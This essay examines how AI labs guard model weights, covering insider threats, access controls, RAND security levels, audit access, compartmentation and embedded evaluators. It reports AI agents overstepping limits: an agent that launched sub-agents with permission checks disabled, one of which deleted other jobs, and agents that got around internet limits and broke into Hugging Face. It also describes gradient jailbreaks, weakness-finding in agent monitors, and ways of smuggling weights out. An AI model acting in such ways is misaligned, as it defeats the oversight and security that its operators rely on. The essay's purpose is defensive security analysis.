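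Separating teams by building keeps out people from other teams but does little about someone on the right team, so companies also have to consider whom they hire. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made a former FBI official, Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. In its stock-market listing documents, it told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments or competitors might pressure employees.

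### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI described rules for weights similar to Anthropic's in a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure. A service called AccessManager sends each request for a sensitive resource to the approvers named in company policy. More than one person has to approve access to storage that contains weights, and the permission expires after a set time. OpenAI also said that its research computers could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list.

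A list of approved destinations catches different thefts than a cap on transfer speed does. If the list is narrow, it can stop even a single page from going to an unknown server. Ding's uploads went to a personal account on Google Cloud, a service that many companies would have good reason to approve. A list that allowed the whole service would not have stopped them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, describes rising levels of protection for model weights. At the lower levels, the company limits who can reach a model's raw weights. At higher levels, it changes its tools so that people cannot open the weights on their own authority, except where their work requires it. The framework describes what different models would need, but it doesn't include the number of people at Google DeepMind who can open the weights of its best model today.

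All three companies have settled on similar principles, that few people should have access and that no one should be able to grant it to themselves. The agreement is encouraging, but if Ding's lawyers were right, most Google employees had access to many of the documents he took, despite the company's need-to-know rule.

### The insiders that Anthropic left out of scope

Anthropic lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard should stop, but a footnote narrows this. The company commits to robust controls against "basic" insider risk, which it defines as the risk from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to such systems or "can request time-limited access", are out of scope, as are insiders working for a foreign state.

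The term "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to a person's access, not their skill. Manning was a junior analyst, but she had access to the systems that held the files she took, as did Snowden, Teixeira and Ding in their own cases. A standard that excludes people who are "sophisticated" in this sense would not have covered any of the four.

Anthropic's controls still apply to these employees despite the exclusion. Two-party authorisation covers the people who can request access, and the egress limit applies to anyone sending data. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders. But it does not claim that its controls are good enough to stop them, even though they are the people most able to steal the weights.

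Anthropic made the exclusion explicit on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the standard. The company may only have been writing down what it had always meant, but the timing gives outsiders reason to wonder whether it could have met a standard without the exclusion.

A critic outside the company later asked about people who don't work for Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and some of their managers can presumably reach the machines. Anthropic says that it protects the weights against corporate espionage teams. If that includes teams at these three firms, Anthropic must be able to stop them inside their own buildings, which the critic thought unlikely. If their staff count as insiders instead, the critic estimated that Anthropic's claim excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people, while people who had read the policy generally guessed 50 to 100.

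Anthropic staff gave answers that were not entirely consistent. One said that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud data centres, as it did elsewhere. Another said at first that the May update had put this threat out of scope. This employee thought that people with authorised access formed a natural group, because they are hard to guard against for similar reasons and a company already has a selfish interest in keeping the group small and well vetted. The employee later said that "sophisticated" insiders meant people authorised to use the weights themselves, and admitted not knowing why the footnote referred to systems that process them. On that reading, cloud workers who can touch the machines but are not authorised to use the weights are still in scope. The employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against these workers, but the critic was not persuaded.

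The narrower reading is more sensible but not what Anthropic wrote. A company that means authorised access to weights can say so in the footnote, and could also publish roughly how many people have that access. The employee agreed to push for clearer wording.

The employee accepted the exclusion mainly because models at this level are chiefly dangerous in the hands of individuals and small terrorist groups, who are unlikely to have an accomplice inside Anthropic. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on opportunistic thieves. This reasoning holds as long as an insider who takes the weights keeps them private. But the employee of Mistral's customer put a model on the internet for anyone to download. If an engineer at Anthropic did the same, the groups that most worry the company could have the weights within hours without stealing them.

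### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the US government, examined what it would take to protect model weights from different kinds of attacker. It described five security levels, each meant to protect against a more capable attacker than the last, and illustrated them with the people, time and money an attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop | Roughly comparable effort |
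|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

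Insiders first appear at level 3. Someone who already has an account can do with little money what an outsider would need a team to do. Against insiders, RAND recommended that labs keep every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to use the weights, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. The White House required similar measures of agencies in 2012.

At levels 4 and 5 the insider problem is harder, because a state can bribe or threaten an employee, or send someone to apply for a job. A lab has to assume that someone with access may be working for the attacker, with professional help. Vetting and deterrence are less reliable against such a person, so the lab has to make sure that nobody is able to take the weights. For level 5, RAND called for research and training on completely isolated networks, and for physical limits on how much data can pass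 between those networks and the outside world. Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection, and that its egress limits are a step in that direction.

A summary attached to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at security level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. It also argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for this work, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

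RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard have similar names but different scopes. SL3 requires protection against insiders, while ASL-3 excludes insiders who can access systems that process weights. A lab could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of RAND's.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below RAND's level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both companies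 below level 3. Reuters could not independently confirm the Financial Times report.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she said was well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security did not match their own warnings about the dangers of AI. She wanted the government to require more of the labs.

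Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outside assessor cannot see how many employees can request access, how carefully colleagues approve requests, or where the egress limit is set. These details determine whether a lab falls slightly above or slightly below level 3. But the assessor could rate a lab too high as well as too low, because a control that seems strict in a written policy may have many exceptions in practice.

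The objection matters much less to the larger finding, because Anthropic had already conceded that finding. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that its protections could not handle sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading AI developer, including itself, could protect against such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

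### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

More than a year after activating the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic therefore still had the same gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, lists ten controls from the report's appendix on weights, including the egress limit, two-party approval and the approved-software list. The company also mentions measures that its 2025 account described only in general terms or not at all. For example, people with special privileges in its cloud systems must re-verify their identity every hour, and the systems block certain operations requested from unapproved locations.

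Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but in the public version it redacted the caveats and didn't show which six controls they applied to. It has a good reason for this, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief. But outsiders can't judge how serious any of the limitations is, and RAND's assessors had the same difficulty. Anthropic could address this by letting a trusted outsider read the full text.

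Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computers from several providers whose security varies, which gives thieves more places to try. It has also made it more difficult to misuse its models or to copy their abilities by collecting their answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Two incidents in the same summary involved people to whom Anthropic or its suppliers had given access. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including one not on general release. The key worked for about two weeks, and Anthropic shut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors got answers from the models but did not get their weights, which suggests that the separation between using a model and holding a copy worked as intended.

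In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many other jobs, and Anthropic learned what was happening only because the jobs had disappeared. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. It can't be sure because it wasn't monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents, so it had no record to examine.

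Nobody stole anything, but the case shows the risk of restricting employees without restricting the software they run. Manning ran the download tool Wget in the background while she did her job. An AI agent can do far more than Wget, and it acts with whatever access the employee has given it. If it can reach the weights, the second person who approved the employee's request has in effect approved the agent too. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping their checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive machines.

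Anthropic intends to close that gap. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The company also plans what it calls moonshot research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was still some way from completing these plans.

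In the Manning, Teixeira and Ding cases, computers logged the copying, but nobody checked the logs until it was too late. Using AI to read the logs could fix this. An AI reviewer can examine every entry and take account of a person's job, which a simple alarm cannot. It will still produce false alarms, and someone will have to decide what to do about the alarms that look real. Teixeira's supervisors faced that kind of decision by September 2022 and left his account open.

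## Research access against compartmentation

In its 2023 post on protecting models, Anthropic conceded that security can interfere with productivity, but thought that creative design could keep the loss small. Whether design can do this depends on what researchers need from a model. A lab can grant several kinds of access to weights, and most of them don't let a researcher leave with a copy of the model.

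### Kinds of access

The narrowest kind of access is querying, in which a researcher sends a model text and reads what comes back. Auditors call this black-box access, and it is enough to test whether a model will help with a dangerous task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew partly on such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, could query the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could also read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

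A researcher can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, without having access to its weights. The researcher uploads examples, the company's computers adjust a copy of the model, and the researcher queries the result. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues that testers need fine-tuning to learn everything a model can do, because a model that refuses a request may still be capable of fulfilling it. Testers also benefit from versions without safety training, which a company can offer through an interface without releasing the weights.

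Researchers can go further by studying a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. They do this to find out what the model has registered about the text, for example whether it has recognised a statement as false.

Some research requires researchers to run their own code on the machines where the weights are loaded. For example, a program can search for an input that makes a model misbehave by calculating the gradient, which shows how to change each number in the input to make the bad output more likely. Repeating this many times can produce strings of gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that a person typing questions would almost never find. Researchers also need this kind of access to switch off part of a model during a computation.

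Someone who holds a copy of the weights can do all of this on any suitable computer, with nobody watching.

| Kind of access | Research it allows | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Testing answers, looking for dangerous abilities by hand | Answers that a competitor could use to train its own model |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Checking whether safety training survives, uncovering hidden abilities | Ways to undo the safeguards |
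| Reading internal activity | Finding out what a model has registered | Details of the design and, in bulk, some of the weights |
| Running code beside the weights | Gradient attacks, switching off parts, most interpretability work | The weights, if the code can send out enough data |
| Holding a copy | The same research on any machine | The whole model |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares the access that 15 techniques require. Ten examine the model itself, and an auditor can use all ten by running code on the company's machines without being able to copy the weights. Four depend on documents, training data or source code. Copying the weights is the only technique listed that requires unrestricted access to them.

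*Beyond Release* (2025) states that interpretability research often requires model weights. A computer has to load the weights, but the researcher doesn't need to own that computer. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a shared service for models with published weights. A researcher writes an experiment as a series of operations and sends it to the service, which runs it on a model too large for most universities to host. The service does not cover private models such as Claude, but a lab could build something similar for its own staff.

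*Structured access* (2022) suggested that developers could let outside researchers do interpretability work on a model through an interface. It also raised the question of how much detail to show, since someone who could study individual neurons might learn more about how to recreate the model than someone who saw only the activity of whole layers.

A researcher who can see a model's internal activations may be able to work out its weights without opening the file that contains them. At its simplest, a layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* and passes on the result, *y = Wx*. Suppose the researcher can choose *x* and see *y* exactly. If *x* has a one in the first position and zeros everywhere else, *y* is the first column of *W*. Moving the one to a different position in each request would reveal a table 10,000 columns wide after 10,000 requests. Real layers do more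 than one multiplication, which makes this harder, but Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor rebuild the model. A thief would still have to take out about as many numbers as the model contains, so a limit on outgoing data helps here too.

### The argument for white-box audits

Auditors who can only query a model can find faults, but they can't prove there are no others, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box access, along with information about how the developer built and tested the model.

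Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor may suspect that a model answers differently when users say they are conservative or liberal. With only query access, the auditor can compare a sample of answers and hope that it is representative. With access to activations, the auditor can train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no such program can do better than chance, the model is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model will almost certainly represent something a user has just told it, so this test will seldom rule out tailoring. Because a model can represent information without using it, the auditor would then have to alter the activations and see whether the answers change.

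The evidence from attacks is stronger. Casper and colleagues cite several studies showing that further training easily removes a model's safeguards, a weakness that an auditor without fine-tuning access would have missed. They also note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open-weight models and then tried them on the private ones.

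That last finding also supports restriction, because those researchers found serious faults in private models without access to their weights. A lab could encourage its staff to develop methods on open or older models and reserve its best model for the final test. This works for general methods but not for questions about a particular model, such as whether it learned to deceive during training.

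Three of the paper's many authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and benefits from better access. Their interest doesn't affect the comparison of techniques, which anyone can check. Companies have interests too, and Casper and colleagues quote Google telling European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They note that Google gave no evidence for this.

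*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because the results reflect how the system will behave in use. It also notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. These points are compatible with white-box audits, since an auditor needs to query the model anyway, but they are a good reason to give auditors only the access a particular audit requires.

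Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, would give evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. They think querying the model might be enough for a minor update, while a sudden jump in ability might call for white-box access and comprehensive information. They also count time as part of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and white-box access is much less useful to an auditor without time to build tools for it.

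### The case for dividing knowledge

The strongest reason for compartmentation in a lab is to protect research secrets rather than weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some AI secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. A limit on outgoing data can't protect a secret that small. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said Anthropic used compartmentation to limit how many people knew about its methods for getting more out of the same computing power.

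OpenAI has also compartmented whole projects. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was working on the project before discussing it in shared offices.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful case for compartmentation in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He thought labs were giving away their training methods through poor security, and that these methods could be worth at least as much to a rival as a tenfold increase in computing power. He wanted strict vetting, constant monitoring, isolated data centres and rigid separation of information.

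Aschenbrenner accepted that this would slow research. He argued that a single lab might not want to give up a tenth of its speed for security if its competitors did not, but that the United States would be better off if every lab did. A country that advances at 90 percent of full speed and keeps its discoveries has a larger lead than one that advances at full speed while rivals steal everything.

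Whether compartmentation helps a lab's lead depends heavily on how much leaks. If rivals obtain a share *L* of a lab's discoveries, its lead grows at its speed multiplied by *(1 − L)*. In Aschenbrenner's example, the open lab works at full speed but leaks everything, which gives 1 × 0 = 0, while the strict lab works at 90 percent speed and leaks nothing, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If rivals instead obtain 30 percent of the open lab's discoveries, and compartmentation reduces this only to 25 percent because people still change jobs and talk, the open lab gets 0.70 and the strict one does slightly worse, at 0.675. If compartmentation cuts leakage to 10 percent, the strict lab does much better, at 0.81. Nobody has published good measurements of these leakage rates, and undetected thefts make them hard to estimate.

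The calculation also counts only one benefit of speed, staying ahead of rivals. Compartments slow safety researchers too, and a lab that understands its own model less well may be in more danger even if its lead has grown.

### What secrecy costs

The economist Daniel Gross has studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War for more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or file for a patent abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could compare what happened in technical areas with and without them, during the war and for years afterwards.

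Gross found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) that companies that received the orders moved their patenting away from the affected areas, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made it harder to turn the secret inventions into products and held back later inventions that would have built on them. But they seem to have worked as intended, because the technology stayed out of public view.

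The study is good evidence that secrecy can do harm that continues after the secrecy ends. It is weaker evidence about AI labs, because the orders kept inventions from the whole economy, whereas a compartmented lab keeps a method from only some of its staff, and the rest can still use it and build on one another's work. But AI labs move much faster than wartime industry did, so a delay of a few months in getting a useful idea to the right team could matter more.

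An interpretability researcher might find an odd pattern in a model's activations that a colleague on the training team could explain in a minute. If compartmentation bars the researcher from knowing about the training method, the colleague can't explain it, and the researcher may spend weeks on a false lead. Neither will necessarily realise that compartmentation caused the delay. A lab that asks its staff how much compartmentation hinders their work will therefore tend to underestimate the problem.

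Compartments also reduce the number of people who can notice wrongdoing and object to it, because employees don't know what happens in projects closed to them. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

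A related worry is that secrecy concentrates power in a small group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses how a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI might use it to seize power. It also considers secret loyalties, in which a model is trained to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. A dozen people working in secret could train such a model more easily than a team whose training data and code hundreds of colleagues can read.

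Nobody has shown that a lab has done this, and the chance may be small. But the possibility makes compartmentation a poor choice for the parts of a project that most need a second look, such as the data that shapes a model's values. Leaking that data would probably help a competitor less than leaking a training trick, while an unnoticed change to it could do far more damage.

### Outsiders with employees' access

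In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave people outside their staff more access. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models by querying them shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

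Evaluators had already tried working inside the labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. This is useful evidence for wider access, because Anthropic's staff could have found them first. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

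In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work under this arrangement. The six members have company equipment, desks and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic said it could not publish some safety-relevant information because it would help criminals or competitors, so it was letting evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*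 (2026).

The new terms were a clear improvement for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under an older agreement. The reviewers had only the internal version of that report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it didn't veto or redact anything. Under the new agreement, Anthropic can require redactions but can't block publication.

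The first large assessment under broad access showed how much those redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It also said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so a reader who saw it might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

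OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including versions of the model from during training | The first phase covers only that run |
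| Transluce | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and raw chains of thought | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI removes parts of the public version.

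Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

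The restriction on conversations seems the hardest to justify. An assessor looking for problems the company has missed can't know in advance which employee has noticed one. The 9/11 Commission made the same objection to need-to-know. Employees are also unlikely to raise a worry if the company will hear about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI already checks what assessors publish, and it could protect its secrets that way while letting them talk to anyone they like.

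In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz also doubted that Goodfire's role was oversight, since it looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

A different objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has acknowledged its staff's strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has over it. The comparison with bank supervisors therefore overstates METR's power, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But this is a stronger reason for a government to give evaluators legal powers than to restrict what they see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits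 that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or settled how to pay for them.

Evaluators add some risk of leaks, since they may work for several labs and unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, limiting what they take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on such waiting periods and a secure on-site workspace. Casper and colleagues thought employees might be the greater risk, because labs regularly recruit one another's researchers. The published terms let evaluators examine models and records on the companies' premises, and none mentions a right to take weights away.

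AI agents that do research also hold access, so a lab needs to count them when it works out who can reach the weights.

### The odds of a leak

Suppose each person who is able to copy the weights has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that one person does not leak is 0.999. If everyone's decision is independent, the chance that none of *n* people leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one leak is

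*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

| People able to copy | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33% | 86% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |

Adding six outside evaluators with copying rights to the 400 would raise the yearly chance of a leak only from 33.0 to 33.4 percent, while adding them to the 20 would raise it from 2.0 to 2.6 percent. A lab that gives copying rights to hundreds of employees can't reasonably exclude a few evaluators on the grounds that they might leak.

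The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and the formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, that nobody influences anyone else, and that leaks come only from people with copying rights who decide to leak. Credentials can be stolen from employees or evaluators, and such theft breaks all of these assumptions. A thief looks for the person with the weakest security, and a single flaw in the login system can expose every account at once. If there is a 1 percent yearly chance that such a flaw lets someone take the weights, the chance of a leak with 20 people rises from 2 to 3 percent, and it can't fall below 1 percent however many more people the lab removes.

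A smaller group may also attract more attention from foreign intelligence services. If only 20 people can copy the weights, a service that identifies them knows whom to bribe or threaten. If that raised each person's yearly chance of leaking to 1 percent, the yearly chance of a leak from the group would be 18 percent instead of 2 percent. Reducing the number of people with access would still have helped, but much less than the table suggests.

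Careless approvals can also weaken limits on copying. Suppose all 400 people need a colleague's consent to copy the weights, and colleagues stop nine out of ten dishonest requests. Each person's effective chance of leaking falls to 0.01 percent, and the yearly chance of a leak falls to about 4 percent, the same as if the lab had cut the group to 40. If colleagues stop only one dishonest request in ten, the yearly chance is 30 percent, hardly better than with no rule. Similarly, if a lab authorises only 20 people to copy the weights but they make copies for anyone who asks, far more than 20 people can effectively copy them.

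### Three designs for 400 researchers

A hypothetical lab with 400 researchers could give everyone a copy of the weights, let everyone work on the weights in place, or give most of them only an interface. Under the last two designs, 20 researchers could still copy the weights, because somebody has to make backups and move models between data centres.

Research is easiest when everyone has a copy of the model. People can use any tool, work on any machine and try an idea without asking. But on the earlier assumptions, the lab has a 33 percent chance of a leak each year, and probably more, since thieves have 400 sets of machines to attack. The lab also can't see what happens on a researcher's own computer, so it might learn of a leak only when the model appeared online, as happened with LLaMA.

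When researchers work in place, they send their code to the machines that hold the weights. The code can read and alter any weight or activation and compute gradients, but it can return only limited results, such as charts, short tables and samples of text. Researchers can develop the code on a small stand-in model with the same structure before running it on the real one, which would spare them much of the frustration of debugging on a closely guarded machine. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for auditors.

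A researcher whose code can read a model's weights could also hide them in the code's results, for example by disguising them as charts of one megabyte each. A compressed model of 500 gigabytes would fill 500,000 charts, which would take nearly 14 years to send out under a limit of 100 charts a day. Under a looser limit of 100 gigabytes a day, it would take five days.

Under the interface-only design, researchers choose from functions that engineers have built, such as querying, fine-tuning and reading certain activations. They can't run arbitrary code, which makes it harder to hide what they are doing, though the interface still has to stop them from rebuilding the weights through repeated requests. But new research often needs a function that nobody has thought of. If each of the other 380 researchers needed one new function a month, and an engineer took two days to build and check it,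 the lab would need 38 full-time engineers for this work. Many researchers would stop asking and study whatever the interface allowed.

To compare the risks, suppose that each of the 380 people without copying rights is a tenth as likely to leak the weights if they work in place, and a hundredth as likely if they use an interface.

| Design | Chance of a weight leak in a year | Main cost to research |
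|---|---|---|
| Copies for all 400 | 33% | Almost none |
| Work in place, 20 can copy | 6% | Checks on results, less choice of tools |
| Interface only, 20 can copy | 2% | Only experiments that the engineers have foreseen |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from removing copies that few researchers need. Replacing work in place with an interface lowers the risk by only three or four more percentage points and rules out some of the most useful safety research. On these numbers, working in place is the better default, and the lab could keep the stricter interface for visitors or staff who only need to query the model.

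The result depends on the shared machines having good controls against copying files out. If working in place only halved each person's chance of leaking, the yearly figure would be 19 percent, and the interface would look much more attractive. A lab can test the controls by having a few trusted employees try to smuggle out a harmless file the same size as the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open research question how different kinds of access affect the risk of theft, and these tests would help answer it.

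None of the three designs does much to protect training methods, which researchers can carry in their heads. The lab could let all 400 people experiment on the weights but tell only a few dozen about its most valuable methods. It would then need a quick way to share a method with a safety researcher who can't explain a result without it.
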